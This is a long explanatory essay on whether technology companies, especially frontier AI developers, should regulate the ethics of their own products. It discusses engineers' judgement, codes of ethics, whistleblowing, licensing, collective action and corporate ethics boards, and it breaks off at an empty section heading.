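# Should technology companies regulate the ethics of their own products, and what would outside oversight need?

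## What self-regulation means and why it is proposed

Self-regulation means that those who make a product also set, check or enforce the rules for it. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators, stockbrokers and fertility doctors have all practised it in some form, usually alongside public law. The main alternative is a public regulator, a state body with legal power to set or apply rules, inspect companies and impose sanctions. The choice matters most while a technology is new, because legislators have not yet decided what its makers owe to everyone else. For some years, the technology may be governed only by its makers' own judgement.

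In late 2026 the dispute is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. President Trump opposes federal legislation and in September agreed to a voluntary accord with six companies instead. Other governments are writing binding rules. The European Union has its AI Act, and American state legislatures are working on narrower laws about chatbots and automated decisions. In November Australia announced six safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government has set no date for the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to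 Operate*.

### Three jobs and five arrangements

Regulating a product involves three jobs. Someone has to set a standard (say, that an AI model must not help a novice make a nerve agent), someone has to check whether the product meets it, and someone has to enforce it by holding the product back or punishing the maker if the product fails. Arguments about self-regulation often treat these jobs as one, but different parties can do them, and a good standard does little good if nobody does the checking. Five common arrangements divide the jobs as follows.

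| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's conscience | The engineer, perhaps guided by a professional code | The engineer | The engineer, by objecting, refusing or resigning |
| Company rules | The company | Its staff, or auditors it hires | Its managers and board |
| Industry body | Competing companies together | The body's staff | The body, for example by fines or expulsion |
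| Supervised self-regulation | The industry body, with a public agency's approval | The industry body, with the agency watching | The industry body; the agency can change or overturn its decisions |
| Public regulator | The legislature and the regulator | The regulator's inspectors, or assessors it accepts | The regulator and the courts |

An industry body, in this sense, is an organisation run and funded by competing companies that writes rules for its members.

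The White House accord is an example of self-regulation. Its signatories have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team that monitors model safety and to hire an external auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Each company therefore writes its own standards, and its staff, its directors and an auditor it has hired check whether it meets them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed the dates, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

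### Technical questions and value questions

Whoever does these jobs faces two sorts of question. Technical questions are about whether a product does what its maker claims. Value questions are about which harms are acceptable, and for whose benefit. For example, a judge might use software that labels each defendant as high-risk or low-risk for missing their hearing if released before trial. If its maker claims that 60% of people labelled high-risk would miss their hearing, against 20% of those labelled low-risk, anyone with enough records of released defendants can test that claim. But no quantity of records can settle the value question of how many people who would have come back to court may be locked up to prevent one missed hearing.

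Fairness falls partly on each side of the line. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and the labels are exactly as accurate as the maker claims for both groups.

- In group A the software gives 500 people the high-risk label, of whom 300 would miss their hearing and 200 would not. Of the other 500, 100 would miss it and 400 would not.
- In group B it gives 250 people the high-risk label, of whom 150 would miss their hearing and 100 would not. Of the other 750, 150 would miss it and 600 would not.

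A label therefore means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. But among people who would have come to court, the software wrongly flags 200 out of 600 in group A (one in three) and 100 out of 700 in group B (one in seven). As long as the groups miss hearings at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no redesign can give the labels the same meaning in both groups and also equalise the rates of both kinds of error (flagging people who would have come, and clearing people who would not), so someone has to choose between these goals.

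Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, proposed in The Conversation that no court should use such a system until an independent audit shows that it is fair and unbiased. An auditor could report both sets of figures, but someone else would first have to decide which set counts as the measure of fairness. A software company's expertise doesn't make it the obvious choice to decide that.

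Public bodies sometimes limit themselves to technical work too. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, offers to work out good practice with developers, which might later inform formal standards. It says it does not want to mandate requirements.

### The case for leaving the makers in charge

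The people who built a product usually know more than anyone else about how it works and how it fails, because they ran the tests and saw the versions that went wrong. An outsider has to learn this from them or hire them. Trump made a similar point when he presented the accord, telling reporters that the models are very complex and that it is very hard for somebody to come and "get into" them.

Shelly Palmer, who heads an advisory firm for the technology and media industries, had made a fuller proposal on the same ground at the 2018 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, with two contributors from the accounting firm PwC. Palmer thought government regulation was too slow and officials were often too poorly informed. But he rejected leaving each company to regulate itself, because a company tends to act only after something has gone wrong and its purpose is to make money for shareholders.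 He wanted an industry organisation for responsible innovation. The leading companies would agree on principles, and the organisation would oversee compliance, levy fines and refer violations to a federal agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. The public shared some of his doubts about government. In a HarrisX poll of April 2018, 53% of American adults wanted the federal government to regulate large technology companies as it does big banks, but only 31% thought it capable of doing so.

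Advocates of "soft law" put more weight on speed. Soft law consists of rules without direct binding force, such as codes of conduct, published best practices and voluntary audits. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from what technology policy writers call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than governments can respond. Federal agencies had already fallen behind on the basic plans that recent AI laws and executive orders required, and major technology bills had failed in Congress despite widespread support. The argument gained further support in September 2026, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances and "elusive" consensus had made the proposals of the House's own AI task force obsolete, as Duball reported.

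Thierer still sees a role for government and law. He wants the government to convene the parties who negotiate best practices, with courts, consumer protection law and the power to recall products as a backstop when developers break their promises. He also allows that some restrictions in advance may eventually become more necessary. The pace of change can also support the case for binding law. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, observed that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. He saw serious safety problems in the near term and called the accord "no substitute for hard law", according to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

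Supporters argue that self-regulation costs less because a company that already tests its product can test it against an agreed standard for little extra money, whereas a regulator would have to build similar laboratories and recruit similar specialists. A statute also tends to treat everything it covers alike, so the makers of harmless products pay for precautions that only dangerous ones need. Thierer also expects heavy-handed rules to weaken the United States against China. Some of the enthusiasm comes from the prospect of profit. At an investors' event in San Francisco in October 2026, founders and funders said that the government's hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defence and security, the Associated Press reported. The industry's savings are a net gain to society only if they exceed any increase in the cost of harm to other people.

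People may also follow rules better when they wrote them. Engineers who drafted a testing rule know its purpose and can extend it to unforeseen cases, while staff who receive the same rule from outside may look for the least demanding way to satisfy its wording. The law also can't require everything worth doing. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who has sat on advisory bodies for both Google and the European Commission, used the term "soft ethics" for what a company chooses to do beyond obeying the law, such as paying its staff more than the legal minimum. His model was Adriano Olivetti, the Italian industrialist whose factory and housing at Ivrea are now a World Heritage Site.

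The last argument for self-regulation is that a government able to license or forbid a powerful technology can also use that power for its own ends. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had received a request to report informally to a White House office. The request is a clear example of the political control of AI that some people fear. It is a reason to keep the regulator independent of the president, but handing the work to the companies is only one way to do that. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, accepts the worry about a regulator under White House control and argues for independent standard-setting and auditing.

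These arguments strongly support involving companies in writing technical standards, where their knowledge is useful and the rules need frequent revision. They offer much less support for letting companies judge their own compliance or decide their own penalties. Palmer's plan, after all, included fines and a federal agency to receive referrals.

### Three objections

The maker of a product gains from a favourable verdict on it, and this conflict of interest can affect testing schedules even when no one is dishonest. According to Duball, company emails seen by The New York Times suggest that OpenAI executives called for faster testing of a model and that the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This was months before the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over which OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit.

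Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that do not. Even a well-meaning company with no rivals would lack a public mandate to decide which risks other people should bear.

### The web industry's experience, 2004 to 2021

Floridi dates the commercial web from 2004, when Facebook launched and Google sold shares to the public. Until then, mostly academics had discussed privacy, bias and disinformation online. He recalls that as public concern grew, managers, legislators and civil servants at meetings in Brussels commonly supported self-regulation, and Facebook pressed for codes of conduct instead of legislation. One such code would have kept children under 13 off the platform. Floridi objected that giving parents more control should not shift legal responsibility onto them. He pointed out that if a child buys alcohol in an English shop,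 the shop is in legal trouble. He still supported self-regulation as a good first step, with law to follow.

Floridi thought self-regulation came of age in 2014, when Google set up an advisory council, which included him, on the "right to be forgotten", a European court ruling that lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. He thought the council had some success, but what followed disappointed him. In 2018 the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had taken personal data from millions of Facebook profiles without consent and used it for political purposes. In 2019 Google created an external council on AI ethics, also including Floridi, which was very short-lived. Companies and other organisations responded to the ethical problems of AI with hundreds of codes, guidelines and manifestos, which he found empty. He considered Facebook's Oversight Board, established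 in 2020, too late because the European Union already had its data protection regulation and was moving towards further laws on digital markets, online services and AI. In 2021 he declared the era of self-regulation over. He attributed its failure to top managers who were unwilling or unable to change strategy, rather than to a lack of resources.

This is one participant's testimony about one industry, and it cannot show how early legislation would have performed. It still carries some weight because Floridi had argued for self-regulation and had reason to hope it would work. As a forecast, it has held up better in Europe than in the United States, where federal policy five years later again rests on voluntary promises. Floridi did credit the period with some useful preparation for law, since industry partners sat on the European Commission's expert group, whose ethical framework fed into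 the AI Act.

*Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (Vardi, 2019) disputes the view, common after Cambridge Analytica, that technology lacked ethics and that new courses and chief ethics officers could fix this. Vardi draws a comparison with cars, beginning with the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908. Cars still kill more than a million people a year, but the fatality rate has fallen for over a century, which he credits to safer cars and roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws, not to ethics training for drivers. Internet companies collect personal data because targeted advertising is enormously profitable and, in many countries, completely legal. He thinks it unreasonable to expect a company to give up such a business. If society finds the business offensive, he argues, it should pass a law against it, as it did with the sale of human organs, which people find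 morally repugnant. He replies to the complaint that regulation chills innovation by saying that chilling certain kinds of innovation is the whole point, though he grants that regulation is a blunt instrument and can have unpredictable effects.

Vardi's comparison with cars is weaker than it seems because he does not separate the law's effects from what carmakers and their customers would have done anyway. His argument about business models does not depend on that comparison. An advertising system that works perfectly would pass any technical test of whether it does what its maker claims, but it would still need everyone's data. The objection to such a system is about values, where the maker's superior knowledge helps least.

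Floridi and Vardi both end by calling for law, but they disagree about what went wrong, and their disagreement matters for AI. Floridi believes the companies could have taken the opportunity they missed, so better leaders could succeed where the earlier ones failed. If Vardi is right, companies with the same incentives will make much the same choices whoever runs them. Vardi thought legislators could leave the hardest cases, such as the size of the largest firms, until later. In The Conversation, he suggested starting with the audit of court software, licence terms in plain language and a duty to disclose data breaches quickly.

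## What an individual engineer can judge and act on

The least formal kind of self-regulation relies on the conscience of the engineers who build the product. They are there from the beginning and don't need permission to examine how it works. But to protect anyone, an engineer has to foresee what the product will do, weigh the harm against the benefit, and get the product changed or stopped. A capable and well-meaning engineer can fail at any of these steps.

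### Foreseeing the effects

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, its makers can change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. An engineer of the time had little reason to predict suburbs where nobody could live without a car, and no engineer could undo those suburbs once they existed.

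Collingridge's dilemma applies only partly to software, since a company can correct a faulty program overnight. It can't so easily take back personal data it has sold or an AI model that strangers have downloaded. Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to include a statement predicting their paper's broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of these statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were. Some discussed effects on society, while others kept to technical consequences such as greater efficiency. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from the whole conference and found that authors discussed benefits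 more readily than harms. They thought better statements would require clearer guidance and stronger incentives from organisers. The conference replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021. Both studies assessed the authors' candour and effort, but neither checked whether the predictions came true, which would be hard to do for the vague ones.

Engineers in companies are usually closer than academic researchers to the eventual use of their work, but how close depends on what they make. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. One, who had developed a general procedure for optimising models, described its applications as potentially endless and could think of no misuse specific to it. Another compared the work to making a machine that makes pipe, where a customer may turn the pipe into gun barrels and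 the machine's maker doesn't know how to stop that. People who worked on finished products saw the uses more clearly, though not always the users. A technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality services to defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers.

*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that only about a third always knew how their code would affect the product's users. Good intentions don't make up for this missing knowledge. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley, 15% of whom worked on products meant to support democracy, such as voting systems and fact-checking tools. Of that group, 68% had seen their product unintentionally undermine the ideals it was supposed to serve. That is roughly 43 of 63 people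 in a non-random sample, but these developers had more reason than most to think about political effects in advance.

Engineers may also overlook an effect because they don't think of it as an ethical matter. The developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) thought of harm mainly as physical harm. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concludes that they often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. For example, someone has to choose the score above which the court software described earlier counts a defendant as high-risk. Choosing that score can feel like routine tuning, but it determines how many people stay in jail.

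Some effects are beyond what any single engineer can judge or act on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only when the customer puts the system into use. A supplier that carefully examined its own component would find nothing wrong.

### Weighing them

An engineer who foresees a harm still has to decide whether it is bad enough to delay the product. That is a value question, and professional bodies publish codes of ethics to help their members with such questions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, has one of the best-known codes in computing, which it revised in 2018 for the first time since 1992.

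That year, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects what people decide. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at work. In one, a developer could copy data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and for each dilemma they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers told about half of them, picked at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not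 differ significantly on any dilemma, among students or among professionals.

This is good evidence against a very large effect, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. Among the professionals, 49 saw the code and 56 did not. If half of those who did not see it chose a given action, the code would have to shift that share by about 27 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the students, the figure is about 35 points. In the vignette on responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of those who did not. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of 30 points.

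The experiment has other limitations. The comparison group was told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general exhortation, and both may have had some effect. Some vignettes left little room for improvement (59 of the 63 students said they would stay late at the office). The participants were also describing what they would do in an imaginary job. An engineer who has to refuse a real manager might find it useful to point to the code, even if reading it had not changed their mind.

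One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept diesel cars' emissions within the legal limit only when it detected an official test. Twelve of the students and 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write such software. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned that they had recognised the scandal, none of whom had been willing to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases may influence developers where principles do not. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the study did not randomise which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

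*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) explains why a code of ethics might make little difference. Codes name values such as privacy and fairness but don't settle what to do when those values conflict. For example, if a robot that looks after elderly people watches them by video, keeping more of the video might help it recognise a fall, but would also expose more of the person's private life. If the code endorses both safety and privacy, the engineer can still pick whichever value favours what the team already wanted to do. Gogoll and colleagues propose that development teams deliberate about such conflicts as part of their ordinary work.

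They also limit what the team should deliberate about. Society should settle through politics whether robots should care for the elderly at all. Managers then decide whether the company will build one, a project team decides what it will be able to do, and the developers decide how to implement it, for instance without storing the video. A developer who notices that her superiors have overlooked a serious issue has a duty to raise it, but the decision isn't hers. This seems right, partly because of her place in the company and partly because AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the wider public, according to *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026).

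### Acting on the judgement

An engineer who has judged correctly still has to change a product that many other people are making. When many people contribute to an outcome, there may be nobody who both did enough and knew enough to bear responsibility for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" in 1980. With the court software, one team might prepare the records, another train the model and another set the threshold. A salesperson might then persuade a county to buy it, and a judge might act on the label. If harmless people go to jail as a result, each contributor can truthfully point to a decision that somebody else made.

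Software engineers divide their work this way on purpose. Since the 1970s they have built large systems out of modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This lets specialists work separately and can make faults easier to repair, but it also affects what engineers feel responsible for. Widder and Nafus describe an engineer who had built a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had written, and he thought the client who put the service into use was ultimately responsible for biased translations. Most of their interviewees acknowledged that harm was possible but thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and says poor record-keeping makes it hard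 to trace where a failure began or who could repair it.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) examine what happens to engineers who object anyway. They surveyed 115 software engineers who had had ethical concerns about their work and interviewed 21 of them. The concerns ranged from single bugs to the purpose of a whole industry, and the small ones were easier to resolve. For example, when an engineer reported a possible safety fault in software for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and traced the problem to a data entry error. Serious crane accidents had been in the news, so everyone wanted the simulations to be right.

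Requests that cost money or annoyed a client were less successful. One engineer had to write a feature that rounded the map coordinates of houses, which would have denied some owners insurance. He proposed that the software flag borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him, so he resigned. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because the only remedy was to close the business.

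Some of these engineers got their way. One refused to release a hospital update that he thought would endanger patients, told his manager to discipline or dismiss him, and made the managers reconsider. Another steered a project away from identifying faces by arguing that the team had too few people for it, rather than by relying on an ethical argument. Several resigned. A few of them believed that their departure had ended the project, but others saw the company hire a replacement. Taking the risk was easier for engineers with savings or no dependants, and harder for those on American work visas, who could have to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

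Widder and colleagues recruited people who had a concern to report, so their study can explain how objections succeed or fail but not how common they are. Olson and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea. Of its 217 respondents, 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues. Among these, 75 (61%) felt their opinions on the issues were valued, and 30 of the 121 who answered a question about intervening (25%) said they could rarely or never do so. Similarly, 31 of 116 (27%) said that sharing their views with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the final product. Most respondents said they could intervene at least some of the time, which is less bleak than the interviews suggest. However, Olson and colleagues recruited respondents through a website that pays people to take part in studies, and more than half of the sample were either white men from richer countries or Black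 women from poorer ones. Black respondents and women were more likely to feel that their opinions counted, so the overall percentages depend heavily on who took part.

Many developers would not object to building something that restricted people's freedom. When Miklian and Hoelscher asked developers what they would do under pressure to build such a product, for example a security feature that could help to watch citizens, 74% said they would build it and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior. More than half of the respondents had at some time regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

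An engineer may have the most bargaining power before taking a job, when declining an offer is easier than resigning. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were looking for work or had just finished looking. Of six factors in choosing a job, the participants ranked pay first (average rank 2.3) and ethical concerns last (5.0). Some had applied to companies whose conduct conflicted with their stated concerns. When told about that conduct, only 55% of them said they were now less likely to apply. The others often cited the pay, the prestige or a desperate job market, and some argued that the company would just hire somebody else.

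This last argument is often correct about a single job. If ten equally good applicants want it, one applicant's refusal changes only who is hired. The argument is weaker for people with rare skills, whose refusal can delay a project, and it doesn't apply when all ten applicants refuse.

### Training, legal protection and licences

Nobody yet knows how much ethics teaching helps engineers at work, though calls for more of it usually follow a technology scandal. Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson (2025), in *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, report that the field has no standard way to measure the effect of such teaching and no good evidence that classroom discussion carries over into professional decisions. The studies that Abdalla and colleagues review mostly rely on students' own reports. In one, first-year students felt more interested in ethical issues and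 better able to deal with them after an ethics module in a technical course. A follow-up found that further modules in the same term did not raise their confidence, and that scores fell between terms until another module restored them.

Nearly all the job-seekers in Abdalla and colleagues' sample had received some ethics teaching, but they still ranked ethics last. The teaching did not outweigh pay, though without a comparison group of untaught students, we can't conclude that it had no effect. Training might well improve the first two steps, as the Volkswagen result hints, but it does much less for the third. Students told researchers that they expected to lose their jobs if they spoke up, and understanding the issue better wouldn't remove that fear.

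Companies also give staff ethics checklists, which can make it easier to raise the concerns listed. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, warn that a checklist can also make every other concern seem inappropriate to raise, especially whether to build the product at all.

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report wrongdoing. McNamara and colleagues recount that Volkswagen's software engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. By 2017 the emissions scandal had cost the company $30 billion, and researchers attributed 59 early deaths in the United States to the extra pollution. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

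Such laws work best when the conduct is already illegal or the statute describes the danger. The engineer at the payday lender could not have reported anything, because the business he objected to was lawful. Protection also tends to come late. A court may award compensation years after a dismissal, and it can do little about a bad reference or an expired visa. Rewards may do more to encourage reporting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

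A professional licence gives an engineer a different kind of power, because an American building authority will generally not accept the structural plans for a large building without a licensed engineer's seal. An engineer who withholds the seal can hold up the building. The developer may look for another engineer to seal the plans, but the replacement would be risking a licence too. After walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the structure. The seal also partly solves the problem of many hands, because it makes one person answerable for work that many people did. Medicine has comparable professional norms and legal duties, and *Power and Play* notes that AI companies lack them.

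Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed licensing the following year, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. In 2013 the US national council that sets engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineering. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the council discontinued it after April 2019. Few programmers had reason to take the exam, because hardly anyone needed a licence to write commercial software. The episode shows that few people seek a voluntary licence, but it is poor evidence about how a compulsory one would work.

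A compulsory licence for AI engineers would need a law specifying which systems require a signature and a board able to withdraw the right to sign. It would also need an agreed body of knowledge to test engineers on, which is a problem when methods change within months. Most of these have to come from outside the profession. Licensing would strengthen the engineer's conscience by putting a public authority behind it.

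### Acting together

Engineers who can't stop a project alone may be able to do so as a group, since a company can replace one person far more easily than a thousand. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company's AI analysed drone footage, and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The employees changed their company's conduct, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

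Technology workers have taken collective action in many cases besides Maven. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, catalogued 150 such actions and examined several successful campaigns. The catalogue can't show how often campaigns succeed, because those that failed early are the least likely to leave a record. Organising also carries risks. *Power and Play* cites Meredith Whittaker, who left Google after organising against its work on military drones and its handling of sexual harassment.

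A group can't form if its potential members don't know about each other. Among the job-seekers in Abdalla and colleagues' study, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field as a whole felt that way. Part of this gap is expected, since a field's general view will be milder than that of its most worried members. But the same pattern appeared for mental health (23% against 6%), and respondents also thought their field cared less than they did about military work. People who believe they are alone have little reason to speak first. Only one of the 21 engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed for *It's about power* had tried to organise a union, and he was doing it alone.

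A public letter can correct such a misperception quickly. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and the total later reached 1,171. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

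The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work, so that society would have them if it needed to slow down. This request was narrower than a call to slow AI down, which is how ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it.

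The Google employees of 2018 asked their employer for something it could do by itself. The signatories of 2026 went to the government because, they said, each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. If people of that rank don't think their own companies can solve the problem alone, a junior engineer's refusal is unlikely to solve it. Employees who act together can have influence within a company that a single employee lacks, but they don't remove the competition between companies.

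### Reporting to someone outside

The engineer's judgement is still useful to the public. Engineers often see a harm before anyone else does, so an outside overseer who never hears from them will learn of many problems only after the damage is done. Of the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 17% and the securities regulator 7%.

Reporting a project also takes far fewer people than stopping it. One report can start an investigation, but refusals stop a project only if nearly everyone refuses, because a manager can give the work to a willing colleague. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 26% said they would refuse to build the freedom-restricting feature or would escalate the matter. If each developer decided independently, a team of ten would include at least one such person about 95% of the time, but it would also almost certainly include someone willing to write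 the feature. The 95% is probably too high, since colleagues influence each other, escalating may mean only mentioning it to a manager, and answering a survey carries no risk.

A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can demand documents, test the product and order a change. *What's my role?* (2024) recounts that Thompson similarly responded to the problem of many hands by proposing additional bodies responsible for oversight. Such a body can also combine what several engineers know, which helps because someone who sees only one module may raise a false alarm or notice only part of a real problem. The crane company found its data entry error only because it investigated after the engineer spoke up.

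However, an overseer can't just wait for reports, because nobody will report a harm that the company's own staff haven't recognised, such as one that appears only when different suppliers' components work together. Reports may also be scarce where they matter most. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, more than half of the developers at social media and advertising companies said they would build the freedom-restricting feature without significant objection.

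## Ethics boards and other checks inside a company

An engineer with a concern usually has to raise it inside the company first. Many technology companies have appointed an ethics team, a review committee, or a board that includes outsiders to hear such concerns. OpenAI reviews new models under its *Preparedness Framework*, a published account of the risks it tests for and what it will do when a test finds them. Under the April 2025 version, an internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards that a powerful model needs before release, and senior management can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees management's decisions, and in 2024 it gained the authority to delay a release, as Peters reported for The Verge.

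How much protection such a review gives depends on who chooses the products to review, what the reviewers see, whether they can stop a product, and who can overrule or dismiss them. Four well-known boards differ on nearly all of these points.

| Board | Who brings it cases | What reviewers see | Can they stop a product? | Who can overrule or dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Google | Draft policies that Google chooses to share | No | Google |
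| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon, which had promised to consult it | Plans for unreleased products | No | Axon's management |
| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Users who appeal, and Meta | The disputed post and Meta's answers to questions | No, but they can order Meta to remove or restore a post | Meta can reject policy advice and stop adding funds |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board (November 2023) | The board can take up any matter | Mostly what management tells it | Yes, if necessary by dismissing the chief executive | Nobody formally, but staff and investors can threaten to leave |

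### Boards that could only advise

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to make recommendations on matters such as face recognition, according to Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019). Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, recalls that she and the other members expected to spend a full day looking for weaknesses in Google's draft face-recognition policy. They would have seen the policy while Google could still change it. But that day was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from them, so they would have had about four days a year for all of the company's work on AI.

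The council never met. Thousands of employees signed an open letter against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google ended the council on 4 April. In an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), it explained that the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

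The council never gave any advice, so we can learn little from it about whether outside advice improves decisions. The dispute was about who should sit on it. One could argue that a company whose products reach everyone should hear from conservatives too, or that James's appointment lent Google's prestige to hostility towards people whom AI might harm. This is a question of values, and Google decided it alone, first when it chose the members and then when it dismissed them all.

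Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, tried an ethics board for longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed, although doing so would have been legal in most American states. The members who later resigned wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that for a time they had seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions.

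In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, noting that Axon had not considered all the possible safety risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers*. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced a much bigger plan, to station armed drones at potential targets of mass shootings and surround those places with live-streaming cameras.

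Axon's operating principles required it to consult its ethics board before going public with its plan for a Taser-armed drone. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, said he "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without doing so. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports Smith's reply that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety. Friedman saw no reason to hurry, since Axon's best estimate was that nothing would be ready for a couple of years. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

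These reviewers knew the technology and had already rejected a milder version of the plan. When the company ignored them, their only leverage was the threat to resign publicly, which a board can carry out only once. That threat may have contributed to the pause, but Axon also faced heavy public criticism, so nobody can say how much. The Markup reported that Axon bought a military drone maker the following year.

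### Binding rulings on single posts

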